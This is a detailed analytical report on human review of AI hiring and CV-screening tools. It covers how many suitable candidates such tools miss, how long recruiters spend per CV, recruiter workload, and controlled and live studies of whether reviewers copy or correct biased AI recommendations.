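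It makes a screening tool look better than it is. In the example above, the vendor could truthfully report that two-thirds of the forwarded candidates were suitable, and the figure would be the same if the tool had missed 500 suitable people instead of 50. Retraining the tool on past interview results doesn't help much, because those results come only from people the tool or a recruiter had already selected. Many employers don't know how their hires turned out. In a 2026 survey of its US members, SHRM found that only 20% of organisations measure the quality of the people they hire.

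Li and colleagues used three methods to handle the missing outcomes. First, they compared scores with results among interviewed applicants only. Second, they used the results of interviewed applicants with similar backgrounds to estimate how rejected applicants would have done. This works only if the recruiters had no important information that was missing from the data. Third, they used the company's random assignment of applications to recruiters, some of whom were stricter than others. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that the strict recruiters were turning away people who were just as good. An employer with several reviewers could easily use this last method by assigning files at random and recording the results.

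A more direct approach is to interview some of the people whom the tool would normally reject. Li and colleagues built an algorithm that favours applicants whose prospects are uncertain, so that the company learns from the result. They estimated that the company would hire 27% of the people this algorithm chose for interview, compared with 32% for a conventional algorithm and 10% for the company's recruiters. Learning about unfamiliar applicants therefore lowered the estimated hiring rate, but the rate was still far higher than under the company's existing practice. These estimates come from past data and do not measure how well the people hired would do the job.

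For the same reason, a reviewer who reopens a rejected file can say only that the CV looks suitable. If the sample includes three candidates who seem to have been wrongly rejected, the employer should interview them. Otherwise it cannot tell whether the tool or the reviewer was right.

### How long recruiters spend on a CV

The best-known figure for how long recruiters spend reviewing a CV is six seconds. It comes from *Keeping an eye on recruiter behavior* (2012), a report on a ten-week eye-tracking study of 30 recruiters by TheLadders, a company that sold CV rewriting. The study found that recruiters preferred professionally rewritten CVs, and the report ends with a link to the company's rewriting service. A writer on the recruitment site ERE called the study little more than an attempt to sell that service.

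The report also uses the six-second figure both for the time recruiters spend reviewing a CV and for the time they take to make an initial "fit/no fit" decision. *How Long Recruiters Actually Spend Reading Your Resume (Data Study)*, from the CV service InterviewPal, reports the first scan and the whole review separately. Across 4,289 reviews by 312 recruiters and hiring managers, the first scan took an average of 11.2 seconds, while the whole review took a median of 1 minute 34 seconds. InterviewPal also has a commercial interest.

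Researchers still use short figures of this kind. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) assumes that a recruiter needs an average of 7.4 seconds per CV, and calculates that a language model could cut screening time by up to 48%. If the 7.4 seconds cover only a first glance, the calculation compares the model with a recruiter who has hardly read the CV.

Lerner and Bergman give a better-documented figure in *Are recruiters better than a coin flip at judging resumes?* In their experiment, 76 technical recruiters each judged about 30 engineers' CVs without an AI recommendation. They compared nearly 2,200 of these judgements with the engineers' results in mock interviews. The median judgement took 31 seconds. Li and colleagues' use of the same number isn't independent confirmation, because they cite this experiment and Bergman worked on both.

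The recruiters' judgments about whom to interview were right 55% of the time. Candidates they gave a 0 to 5% chance of passing the technical interview passed 47% of the time. When two recruiters judged the same CV, they agreed 64% of the time. The engineers were all users of interviewing.io, the interview-practice company that Lerner runs, so they may be harder to judge from a CV than ordinary applicants. But the recruiters earned extra money for accurate predictions, which should have made them more careful than usual.

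Recruiters who spent more than 45 seconds on a CV tended to judge it more accurately, and Lerner and Bergman write that 15 extra seconds appear to raise accuracy by 34%. The recruiters chose their own pace, so requiring everyone to slow down might not have the same effect. In an earlier experiment, Lerner found a median of 1 minute 40 seconds per CV and no benefit from taking longer. More time is probably necessary for a good review, but an employer can't assume it is enough.

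Recruiters are poor at estimating how long they spend on a CV. Most said they spent at least four minutes, according to a press release from TheLadders (2012). Even given that study's weaknesses, an employer shouldn't set review time by asking recruiters how long they take.

At ten seconds a file, a reviewer could go through all 1,000 applications in the example in 2 hours 47 minutes, barely longer than it takes to read 50 rejected applications properly. The employer could then truthfully say that a person had looked at every application, even though a reviewer reading 238 words a minute would have read only about 40 words of each. The CVs in *Application of LLM Agents in Recruitment* averaged more than 500 words.

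The random sample still has a 95% chance of containing a missed candidate, but the reviewer may not notice. If someone reading this fast recognises one missed candidate in five, the chance of finding at least one in the sample drops to about 46%, and reading all 1,000 files would find ten of the 50. A careful reader can also be inconsistent. The CV-writing company Kickresume showed recruiters the same CV twice and found that they stuck to a favourable verdict only 40% of the time. Having two people independently read each of the 50 sampled files would add only 2.5 hours.

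### How many applications each recruiter handles

Published averages for applications per vacancy vary by a factor of eight. HR Dive (2026) reports 257.6 applications per job in 2025 among customers of the recruiting software firm Employ, up from 207.2 in 2024. Another software firm, iCIMS, counts 31 applicants per open role, according to BioSpectrum Jobs' *AI Is Reshaping Early Career Hiring Expectations, New ICIMS Data Reveals* (2026). Workday's October 2026 report put the median at 69 per filled role, up from 58 a year earlier, according to Past the Bots' *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026), a blog post by a CV-checking service.

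Some of this variation comes from how the figures are calculated. A few very popular vacancies raise an average but not a median, and applications per hire include those for vacancies that nobody filled. The rest comes from differences between the firms' customers. Greenhouse's *The Hire Standard* (2026), which covers 161.8 million US applications up to August 2026, reports 194 applications per hire overall, but 171 at the largest companies and 474 at the smallest. Even a widely repeated number can be uncertain at its source. For example, Li and colleagues cite the same 2021 industry study for an average of 250 applications per corporate posting in their main text and 200 in a footnote.

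An employer should use its own count of applications per role, because that count determines how much a person can feasibly review. At three minutes a file, 31 applications take about an hour and a half, 69 take three and a half hours, and 258 take almost 13. An employer that receives 31 applications per role should have a person read every application it rejects.

Application volumes have risen over several years, but not everywhere in 2026. LinkedIn's chief executive said in September that job seekers were sending 30% more applications than before the pandemic (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). In Australia, applications per advert reached a record in November while the number of adverts fell (The Queenslander, 2026, *Pay rising but more job hunters vying for same roles*), so the record was partly due to fewer jobs. At Greenhouse's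 US customers, by contrast, applications per hire fell from 249 in January to 199 in August because companies hired more people from a steady number of applications.

European figures are scarcer. UK graduate vacancies attract 140 applications each, according to HireVue's *Global Early Careers Benchmark 2026*. According to a Greenhouse webinar notice on Recruiting Headlines' *The Hire Standard*, which describes data from over 800 European organisations, applications rose 385% between 2022 and 2025 while recruiter teams shrank by 57%. If both figures described the same employers, applications per recruiter would have risen about elevenfold. That is hard to reconcile with Gem's *Key takeaways from the 2026 Recruiting Benchmarks Report*, in which recruiters handled 93% more applications than in 2021. Both companies sell recruiting software, but Gem's figure is easier to believe.

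Gem's recruiters had 13.4 open roles at a time. SHRM's survey, which counts roles over a whole year, found a median of 25 per recruiter, up from 20 in 2025. In organisations with more than 5,000 employees, the median rose from 60 to 100. At 200 applications per role, a recruiter with 25 roles would need 250 hours a year to read every file for three minutes, or about a seventh of a working year of 1,700 hours. A recruiter with 100 roles would need 1,000 hours, and would also have to hold interviews and deal with hiring managers. Many employers could therefore have recruiters read every application, but the largest could not, at least with their present staff.

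Workload also determines where the cut-off goes. In Gem's data, only 8% of applicants get past the initial screening. If the employer in the example forwarded 80 applications instead of 150, even a perfect tool would leave 70 of the 150 suitable people below the cut-off. To avoid this, the employer would need more interview slots or fewer applicants.

Some employers save time by having an AI interviewer do the first screening. *Better Together* (2025) calculates that this would cut recruiters' screening work from about 160 hours to 82 for the same 35 interviews with hiring managers, because more of the remaining candidates passed the next round. But only 25% of the invited applicants completed the AI interview, which took 30 to 40 minutes. Some of those who dropped out were presumably suitable, but the employer knows no more about them than about applicants below a cut-off.

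### What AI-written applications change

Applicants who use AI can apply for more jobs, and their applications reveal less about them. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied what happened when the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The letters became better tailored to the job posts, but the correlation between tailoring and getting an employer response fell by 52%. Employers relied more on work histories.

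*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) used data from the same marketplace to simulate what would happen if written applications revealed nothing about ability. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before language models arrived, and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is the extreme case, and a freelancer's bid for a short project differs from an application for a permanent job. Still, a reviewer with three minutes should probably spend them on the work history rather than the cover letter.

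A chatbot can also rewrite a CV in the words of the advert, which raises its score in tools that score CVs on their similarity to the job description. The shortlist is therefore likely to include more candidates who should not be on it.

Reviewers can overreact to this. In interviews with 22 US recruiters for *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026), some had begun to distrust CVs that matched the job too well, and one treated bold type as a warning sign. *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* (Cawley, 2026) reports a study in which 90% of recruiters admitted rejecting real candidates they had mistaken for AI. A reviewer who rejects good applicants from the shortlist for this reason adds to those the employer already misses. Employers should tell reviewers to check the facts in a CV and not to treat polished writing as evidence against an applicant.

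### How targets and deadlines lead recruiters to accept rankings

All the recruiters interviewed for *Finding the Magic Sauce* (2023) named lack of time as a problem. They said that high volumes and the pressure to find someone quickly left them a few seconds to a few minutes per CV. Participants in the *Humble AI in the real-world* workshop also described having too little time for detailed reviews.

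Surati and colleagues spoke with recruiters who used generative AI between September and December 2025. One used an AI filter for first screening and saw no need to double-check whom it removed. Another used an AI agent that approved 15% of candidates, and she moved them to the next interview "almost blindly", yet still felt in control because she was the person responsible. A third said that colleagues could check AI summaries of interviews against the full transcripts but very rarely did.

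Recruiters felt pressure to use AI for several reasons. One recruiter's company had made it a corporate goal for the following year to become more productive by using AI, and a leader there had told her and her colleagues to look for ways to use it more. Others saw colleagues filling jobs faster, or turned to filters because they were receiving so many applications. None of this is an order to accept the tool's ranking, but reopening rejected files slows down a recruiter whose target is to fill jobs quickly, and missed candidates don't appear in anyone's results.

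The recruiters described both lack of time and trust in the tool, so these interviews can't show how much of the deference is due to each. The sample is also small. Surati and colleagues contacted 560 people on LinkedIn to find 19 of their participants, and included only people who already used generative AI. Measuring how much a tighter deadline changes decisions would require records from live recruitment, such as those from busy periods at the job site Jobindex.

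Article 26 requires employers to give reviewers support. The most basic form is to schedule hours for review and exclude them from any speed target, so that a recruiter with ten hours set aside for reading can use them all without lowering their measured speed.

### How overload shows in the logs

Employers can often tell from a tool's logs that reviewers are overloaded, if it records when a reviewer opens and closes each file and what they decide. The AI Act doesn't clearly require hiring tools to log all of this, so an employer should ask the vendor what the tool records before buying it.

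Research on email shows the limits of such records. *Characterizing Reading Time on Enterprise Emails* (2020) estimated reading time from the moment a message appeared on screen to the moment another replaced it. The study excluded times under one second and notes that people may open a message only to delete it. A recruiter can also leave a CV open during lunch, so a long viewing time is only weak evidence that someone read the file, though a very short one is strong evidence that nobody did.

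Suppose a recruiter in the example confirms all 850 rejections between one and five o'clock. That is 17 seconds each with no breaks, or enough time to read about 67 words. Less extreme cases take some comparison. Signs of overload include:

- rejections that the reviewer confirmed without opening the file;
- long runs of identical decisions a few seconds apart;
- a median time per file that falls as the queue grows;
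- overrides that become rare just before a deadline or late in the day.

A reviewer can spot a missing licence in five seconds, so the pattern across hundreds of files is better evidence of careful review than the time taken on any one file. Lerner and Bergman's recruiters, who had no tool to follow, spent a median of 44 seconds on the candidates they rejected and 25 on those they wanted to interview. If an employer's logs show the reverse, with a minute for each recommended candidate and three seconds for each rejection, the reviewers are probably confirming the tool's rejections without assessing them. The employer needs a separate test to find out whether reviewers would notice a wrong recommendation.

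It's best to look at these figures for the whole team, because recruiters may resent being timed and software that rates individual reviewers may itself be a high-risk system.

If the logs show that reviewers are overloaded, the employer has to add hours or reduce the number of files, because telling reviewers to be more careful doesn't give them more time. In ten hours, a reviewer can spend three minutes on each application in the shortlist and on each of 50 random rejections, but only 36 seconds on each if the employer tells them to read all 1,000 applications.

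## Reviewing for discrimination: what controlled experiments found

A reviewer with three minutes per file has time to read it but may still repeat the tool's discrimination in their own decisions. Employers rarely know how biased their tool is or what their reviewers would have decided without it. In an experiment, researchers set or measure the bias and have some people make the same decisions without the tool, so they can see what the review changes.

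Suppose a tool picks the man in 70% of pairs made up of a man and an equally good woman. Reviewers who also pick the man 70% of the time have copied the bias. At 60% they have corrected half of it, and at 80% they have added to it. What the reviewers would have done without the tool also matters. If they would have picked the man 45% of the time, a result of 60% is better than the tool's, but the tool has turned their slight preference for women into a larger preference for men. An employer should compare the result with 70% to find out whether reviewers improve on its tool, and with 45% to find out whether the tool is making its recruiters less fair.

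### A fair tool and a discriminatory one

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 people who worked in HR or banking in Italy and Germany. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public play the applicants. For the hiring task, each added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. For the banking task, each received a loan, which the researchers tripled, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers therefore knew how well every applicant had done.

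They then trained models to predict these results. The "generic" models used an applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" ones left out gender and nationality. The researchers had first tried bias-reducing software, but couldn't get satisfactory results when protecting both characteristics at once. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Leaving out gender and nationality stopped the fair models from grading anyone up for being male or German, but it doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since income can also differ between men and women.

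In the summer of 2023, the professionals each made 12 choices between two applicants. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 used the fair tool and 477 used the generic one. The screen showed each applicant's six characteristics, and the tools added a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. HR professionals earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums.

The researchers told users of the generic tool that its grades were based partly on gender and nationality, and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They also showed users how much weight the tool gave each characteristic, and asked questions to check that users had understood.

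### How far the professionals followed the advice

The EU Policy Lab, the Centre's policy design team, has summarised the result in two articles. *Fair decision-making* (2024) said that reviewers "largely ignored AI advice". *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) said that reviewers were just as likely to follow an unfair tool as a fair one. These statements are compatible, but neither gives the size of the effect.

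Even when one applicant's overall grade was two levels higher than the other's, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if they had ignored the grades. Following the tool in one pair out of ten and choosing at random in the other nine would produce a rate of 55%. The professionals followed both tools about equally.

"Largely ignored" is therefore a reasonable description of the individual choices, but the grades still influenced them after the researchers accounted for the applicants' characteristics. A small influence in the same direction, repeated over thousands of choices, can change how many people from each group get hired.

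In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The hiring results support this. When HR professionals used either tool, the applicants they chose had solved 59.9 sums on average, compared with 59.1 without AI. That was no better than choosing at random. The applicants recommended by the generic tool had solved 64.8, and those recommended by the fair tool 61.2. These figures probably make the tools look better than they are, because the models were trained on data from the same 528 people. Still, the professionals gained almost nothing from useful advice.

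The professionals also rated the two tools as equally fair, although the researchers had told them that one discriminated. Their self-reported reliance on the tool was not significantly related to how often they followed it. An employer that surveys its reviewers about fairness and reliance will therefore learn little about their decisions. A warning in the instructions may not have much effect either, since these professionals had just read an explicit one.

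### Results for gender and nationality

Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. Gaudeul and colleagues' estimates imply that a woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over a man with an otherwise identical profile. The tendency came from the HR professionals, even though they had said beforehand that they preferred men.

This advantage for women disappeared with the fair tool. The generic tool also shifted choices towards men, but the two publications differ on how far. In the conference paper, the bias against men became a bias against women. In the full report's main analysis, the bias against men only shrank overall, though it reversed among male professionals, and the tool's gender grades had only a marginal effect. The safest reading is that the generic tool removed women's advantage and put them at a disadvantage when the reviewer was a man.

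The nationality results are clearer. Professionals who used the generic tool chose Italians less often, so they copied some of its bias. German professionals disfavoured Italians without AI and continued to do so with the fair tool, even though its grades did not contain that bias. The report is inconsistent about whether the generic tool changed the choices of Italian or German professionals more.

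The reviewers' decisions favored men much less than the generic tool did on its own. But reviewers who mostly disregard a tool reduce the influence of both its bias and its accuracy, and deciding at random would do the same. Nothing in the results suggests that the professionals selectively overrode the discriminatory recommendations.

### What the professionals said in interviews

The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants and held group workshops with seven of them. In the interviews, people repeated part of the task while thinking aloud, then saw how the tool had reached its grades.

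Many participants judged the recommendations by what their employer would want. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. A German banker asked whether to take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, then answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most of those interviewed did not know whether their company had an organised way of preventing discrimination, especially by AI.

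They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether past decisions had turned out well. They also believed that they could judge individual cases better than the tool could, especially when interviews were involved. The experiment does not support that belief, although people who normally work with full CVs and real interviews might fairly object that six facts gave them little to judge.

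Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these views are, but the views suggest one reason a reviewer might notice discrimination and not correct it. A reviewer who thinks their job is to represent the company's interests may not override a biased score unless the company has said it wants them to.

### Five CVs, three picks and four minutes

Participants in a University of Washington experiment behaved very differently. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited people in the United States through an online platform and asked them to screen CVs for 16 jobs. Half the jobs were well paid, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner, and half were low paid, such as housekeeper and usher.

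Each screen showed a job description and five CVs. Two belonged to white men, and two to men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student association, indicated race. A language model had written the work histories, and 40 other people had rated them so that the researchers could pick four of similar quality for each job. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, which helped disguise the study's purpose and showed which participants weren't paying attention. After four minutes the CVs disappeared, and participants had to choose three candidates to interview.

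Everyone did this four times, first without AI and then with three simulated tools in random order:

- a neutral tool, which recommended one white candidate and one from the other group;
- a moderately biased tool, which favoured one group about as often as real language models had favoured white candidates in the researchers' own simulation;
- a severely biased tool, which recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

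Some participants saw bias in one direction and some in the other. The researchers removed screens on which a participant had picked the unqualified candidate and screens affected by an error in the recommendations. That left 528 participants and 1,526 scenarios.

Anyone who picks three of the four qualified candidates must take two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often the majority were white.

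| Recommendations | Tool, well-paid jobs | Reviewers, well-paid jobs | Tool, low-paid jobs | Reviewers, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
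| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without AI, or with the neutral tool, participants showed no significant preference for either group. With a moderately biased tool, they copied the bias almost exactly, and their rate of preference was within about six percentage points of the tool's. With a severely biased tool, they corrected between 9% and 15% of the bias.

The much-quoted figure of 90% comes from the severe condition for well-paid jobs, where the favoured group got the majority of the places about 90% of the time. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) wrongly attributes this figure to "moderately biased AI". With moderate bias, the favoured group got the majority in 70 to 77% of cases. This result is probably more relevant to employers, because the researchers based the moderate rates of bias on real models. The evidence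 for it is slightly weaker, however, since three of the eight comparisons between moderate bias and no bias were not statistically significant.

In the University of Washington's own account of the study, Kyra Wilson says that people accepted the tool's bias unless it was obvious. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one. If reviewers followed the tool on nine screens out of ten, whatever its bias, their selection rate would differ from a severely biased tool's by ten percentage points, but from a moderately biased tool's by only about five. A study of this size could easily fail to detect the smaller difference.

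The participants' answers about the tool provide better evidence that people notice some kinds of bias. Those who called its recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, with white candidates recommended for well-paid jobs and non-white candidates for low-paid ones. When the severe bias ran the other way, they changed their choices by 49.3%. They may have been on guard against familiar discrimination but not the unfamiliar kind. A low opinion of the tool did little to protect participants from its influence. Those who rated its recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the tool recommended only non-white candidates.

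Each participant saw just one screen from the moderately biased tool, so nobody could have spotted a pattern across many recommendations, though a recruiter who uses the same tool for months might.

### The association test and hiring experience

Participants also took an implicit association test, sorting words and pictures by pressing keys as quickly as they could. Someone who is faster when white faces share a key with high-status words is scored as associating the two. Some took the test before screening CVs and others afterwards.

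Participants who took it first made less stereotyped choices. For well-paid jobs, preference for Black candidates rose by 13.0% and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7%. For low-paid jobs, preference for Asian candidates fell by 12.6%. The University of Washington reported this as a 13% drop in bias, which overstates the result. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was.

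The pattern also comes from all the screens combined, including those without AI, so it doesn't show that the test helped anyone resist a biased tool. If a tool already favours Black candidates for well-paid jobs, pushing reviewers in the same direction would increase the bias. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices. They took the test minutes before screening, so the study doesn't show how long any effect from bias training would last.

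In an exploratory analysis, Wilson and colleagues found no detectable difference in how participants responded to the tool according to whether they had hired or managed people before. Participants reported their experience on a three-point scale, and the most common answer was a small amount. The finding is a good reason not to assume that a manager who has hired a few people will resist a biased ranking. It is weaker evidence about full-time recruiters, because the study did not specifically seek them as participants.

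### When some candidates are the right answer

In the Washington experiment, people could follow the tool without choosing a weaker candidate. Someone who must drop one of four equally good candidates needs a way to break the tie, and a recommendation provides one. No single choice was a mistake, but together the choices were discriminatory.

In an earlier experiment, only some of the candidates were correct choices. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, showed online workers eight short professional biographies with the job titles removed and asked them to find the four people in a given occupation, such as surgeon. The other four worked in a similar occupation, such as physician. Each group of four had equal numbers of men and women.

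Some workers received no recommendations, while the rest saw ones from a neural network, from a simpler model that weighs individual words, or from a coin flip presented as AI. All three kinds looked the same on screen and came without reasons.

People working alone found 52 to 61% of the right candidates, depending on the occupation. They found 61 to 70% with the neural network and 66 to 75% with the word-based model. Both models did better without people, finding 78 to 89%.

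The effect on gender bias depended on the model. Workers without help identified 9 percentage points more of the female paralegals than of the male ones. The neural network alone had a gap of 11 points in the same direction, but workers helped by the network had a gap of 3 points, which was not statistically significant. For teachers, the gap fell from 10 points for workers alone to 2 with the network's help.

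The word-based model had the opposite effect. For surgeons, people working alone had a gap of 6 points in favour of men, too small to be significant. The gap was 16 points for the model and also 16 for people using it. For paralegals, the gap was 9 points for people alone, 23 for the model and 15 for people using it, so reviewers corrected some of the model's bias but were still less fair than without it.

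When the word-based model was wrong about a candidate, people also went along with it more often, 70 to 81% of the time compared with 50 to 66% for the neural network. Peng and colleagues suggest that the word-based model's choices made more intuitive sense to people, but they did not test this. Something other than the model's bias may explain part of the 16-point gap for surgeons, because workers who saw coin-flip recommendations had a significant gap of 13 points in favour of men.

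These two models were about equally accurate, so an employer could not have learned from accuracy tests which one would make reviewers less fair. The employer could have found out only by testing the tool and the reviewers together.

### Correcting a score without noticing the bias

In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) gave 260 German-speaking participants a simulated hiring tool that scored applicants from 0 to 100%. Participants could change each score with a slider. Nearly half were students, and 78.5% had no experience in human resources.

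Participants assessed eight men for a management job and eight for a software job. In each group, two applicants had Turkish names and photos, and each was as well qualified as a particular German applicant. The fair version of the tool gave both men in such a pair almost the same score. The biased version scored the Turkish applicant ten points lower and included no Turkish applicants in its final selection.

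People who saw the biased scores made slightly larger changes, mainly by marking German applicants down and one of the Turkish applicants up. On average, their changes narrowed the ten-point gap by about six points. But people who saw the fair scores also raised Turkish applicants relative to German ones, by nearly two points, so the bias itself probably prompted a correction of about four points. Participants varied widely, and some moved scores a long way in either direction.

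When the researchers asked directly whether the tool had favoured one group, about 60% of participants who had used the biased version had not noticed. Many people apparently correct an individual score because it looks wrong for that applicant, without realising that the tool is wrong about a whole group. These corrections help the individual applicant but don't prompt the employer to report the tool, which Article 26 may require.

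### Do reviewers follow advice that suits their prejudices?

The idea of selective adherence comes from research on public-sector decisions. As Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach describe it, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no general automation bias in their experiments, but participants were more likely to follow a negative recommendation when it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

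The evidence from hiring is weaker. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach compared three measures of attitudes towards Turkish people with the size of the changes participants made in each of the two rounds. Only one of the six correlations was significant. Participants with warmer feelings towards Turkish people made larger changes in the management round. That correlation was 0.156, which would explain about 2% of the variation, and with six tests it could well be due to chance. The measure of changes was also a poor fit for the question, because it added up changes to all eight applicants' scores in both directions. Someone who lowered the Turkish applicants' scores further would have counted as relying less on the biased tool. Participants with more negative attitudes were also less likely to notice the bias at all, which is more worrying for oversight.

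In the Joint Research Centre study, the professionals' own preferences affected whom they chose. The conference paper concludes that they overrode the fair tool to suit their preferences and followed the generic tool more often when it agreed with them. Yet in the same paper, stated preferences had about as much influence without AI as with either tool. If people had used the advice selectively, their preferences should have mattered more when they had advice to use. The simplest explanation is that they applied the same preferences to every task and also gave the tool a little weight. The generic tool's stronger effect on men's choices suggests selective adherence, but it is a single result.

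In another German experiment, *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management*, participants without AI often chose candidates whom the researchers presented as being of a foreign race. The tool's recommendations were meant to help these candidates, but participants were less likely to choose such a candidate when the tool recommended one. The researchers attribute this to algorithm aversion.

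Employers should take selective adherence seriously, because a few prejudiced reviewers could do harm without noticeably changing the average. But these experiments don't show that it is the usual error among hiring reviewers. There is better evidence that reviewers simply copy the AI's recommendations or stick to preferences they already had.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Reviewers | Candidates | What reviewers knew about the bias | Result |
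|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | HR and banking professionals | Different, with known results | The researchers told them | Weak copying, plus the reviewers' own bias on nationality |
| Wilson and colleagues | US online participants | Four of equal quality | Nothing | Copied moderate bias, corrected a little of severe bias |
| Peng and colleagues | US online workers | Four right, four wrong | Nothing | Corrected or copied, depending on the model |
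| Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach | Mostly students and employees without HR experience | Matched pairs | Nothing | Corrected part of the bias |

The professionals followed the AI's advice far less than the Washington participants did, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show whether professional experience explains the gap. Neither study gave the same task to both recruiters and people with no hiring experience.

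The difference between the tasks probably explains more. The Washington participants had four minutes to read four serious CVs of about equal quality, and then had to choose from memory. The recommendation was the easiest thing to remember. The professionals in Italy and Germany saw six facts about each of two people on one screen, and had just told the researchers which characteristics they valued. They could apply their own criteria in seconds and had little need for a grade. Real screening, with long CVs and little time, is more like the Washington task.

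Using equally qualified candidates makes the tool look more influential than it would be if one CV were plainly better. The result still matters for borderline reviews, where candidates are often nearly equal. Having a right answer is also not enough to stop people from following a tool's mistakes, since participants in Peng and colleagues' experiment accepted most of those made by the word-based model.

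Obvious bias seems to deter reviewers less than one might hope. The Joint Research Centre told people that the tool took gender and nationality into account, and they followed it as often as the fair one. In the Washington experiment, people followed the tool most of the time even when it recommended nobody from one group. Neither result means that reviewers can't detect discrimination, since they may notice it without acting on it.

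The studies agree most that a fairer tool helps, within limits. Washington participants chose evenly when the recommendations were even. With the fair tool, the professionals' preference for women disappeared, but the German professionals' preference for Germans remained. An employer therefore has to check the selection rates that the reviewers and the tool produce together, because it can't rely on either to correct the other's bias.

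Reviewers in all of these experiments could also see every candidate, including those the tool did not recommend, which made their job easier in one respect. Recruiters at work, however, know their employer and the job, and may be held responsible for a bad choice. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) analyses live recruitment at the job site Jobindex, where recruiters working by hand produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's.

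## What live recruitment shows about people working with AI recommendations

Jobindex is Denmark's largest job portal and also a recruitment agency. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people who might suit a vacancy, then contact them. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Mesut Kaya and Toine Bogers analysed 58,765 of these jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. Unlike experimenters, they could not control the tool's bias or the candidates' quality, but the recruiters were doing their ordinary work.

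### How Jobindex's recruiters use the AI's list

For each vacancy, a model compares the text of the job posting with that of the CVs and recommends 100 candidates. Recruiters can check this list and then look for more people with an ordinary search engine, or skip the list and use only the search engine, which offers keywords, job titles, locations and filters. Recruiters checked the list for 37,070 jobs and skipped it for 21,695. On average, they viewed about 106 candidates per job and contacted 23.

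The search results hide names, photos, dates of birth and gender, so a recruiter can't simply notice that the AI has recommended mostly men and add some women.

This setting is easier for a reviewer than screening applications. The people in the database have not applied for the job, and the recruiter's own search can still find someone the AI leaves out. An applicant below a screening tool's cut-off usually has no such second chance.

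### The parity ratio in small numbers

Suppose 500 women and 500 men have CVs online, and recruiters contact 14 of the women and 20 of the men. The selection rate is 2.8% for women and 4% for men, so the parity ratio is 2.8 divided by 4, or 0.7. Contacting three more women would raise it to 0.85. The ratio also depends on how many women were available. If only 250 women had CVs online, contacting 14 of them would give a rate of 5.6% and a ratio of 1.4, although recruiters would still have contacted more men than women.

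Kaya and Bogers calculated this ratio for each month and averaged the results. To find out what would have happened without recruiters, they took the AI's highest-ranked candidates for each job, up to the number the recruiter contacted.

| Who chose the candidates | Jobs | Parity ratio | Women per 100 men, if equal numbers were online |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alone (its top picks) | All 58,765 | 0.699 | 70 |
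| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 21,695 | 0.813 | 81 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, all contacts | 37,070 | 0.854 | 85 |
| – contacts taken from the AI's list | 37,070 | 0.791 | 79 |
| – contacts found by later manual search | 37,070 | 0.876 | 88 |

Recruiters working alone chose women and men more evenly than the AI did, and recruiters who also used the AI's list had the most even results. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination is "more than the sum of its parts". There is good evidence that recruiters chose more evenly than the AI, but much weaker evidence that the AI's list made them fairer.

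The size of that second effect is also uncertain. The paper's text gives the difference between combined and human-only recruiting as 0.063, but the means in its table differ by only 0.041. The larger figure is the gap between recruiters working alone and the later manual searches, so it may be in the wrong sentence.

### Did the AI's list make recruiters fairer?

Recruiters chose which lists to check, often based on how difficult a job seemed and its industry. This matters because the study compares the people contacted with everyone whose CV was online, not with those who could do the job.

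Suppose the database of 500 women and 500 men includes 100 electricians, 20 of them women. A recruiter contacts a tenth of the electricians of each sex, or two women and eight men. The parity ratio is 1 among electricians but 0.25 across the whole database. A recruiter who checks the AI's list for office jobs and skips it for electricians will therefore appear fairer when using the AI, even if the list doesn't change whom they contact.

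The AI's untouched lists provide a rough test of this, because they reflect the jobs and not the recruiters' choices. The AI's full list of 100 had a ratio of 0.659 in the jobs that recruiters checked and 0.642 across all jobs, which implies a ratio of about 0.61 in the jobs they skipped. The AI's lists were therefore about 0.05 more even in the checked jobs before any recruiter had looked at them. That gap is slightly larger than the 0.041 by which recruiters who checked the list outperformed those who skipped it. The same calculation for the AI's top picks gives a gap of about 0.03, which would still account for most of the difference.

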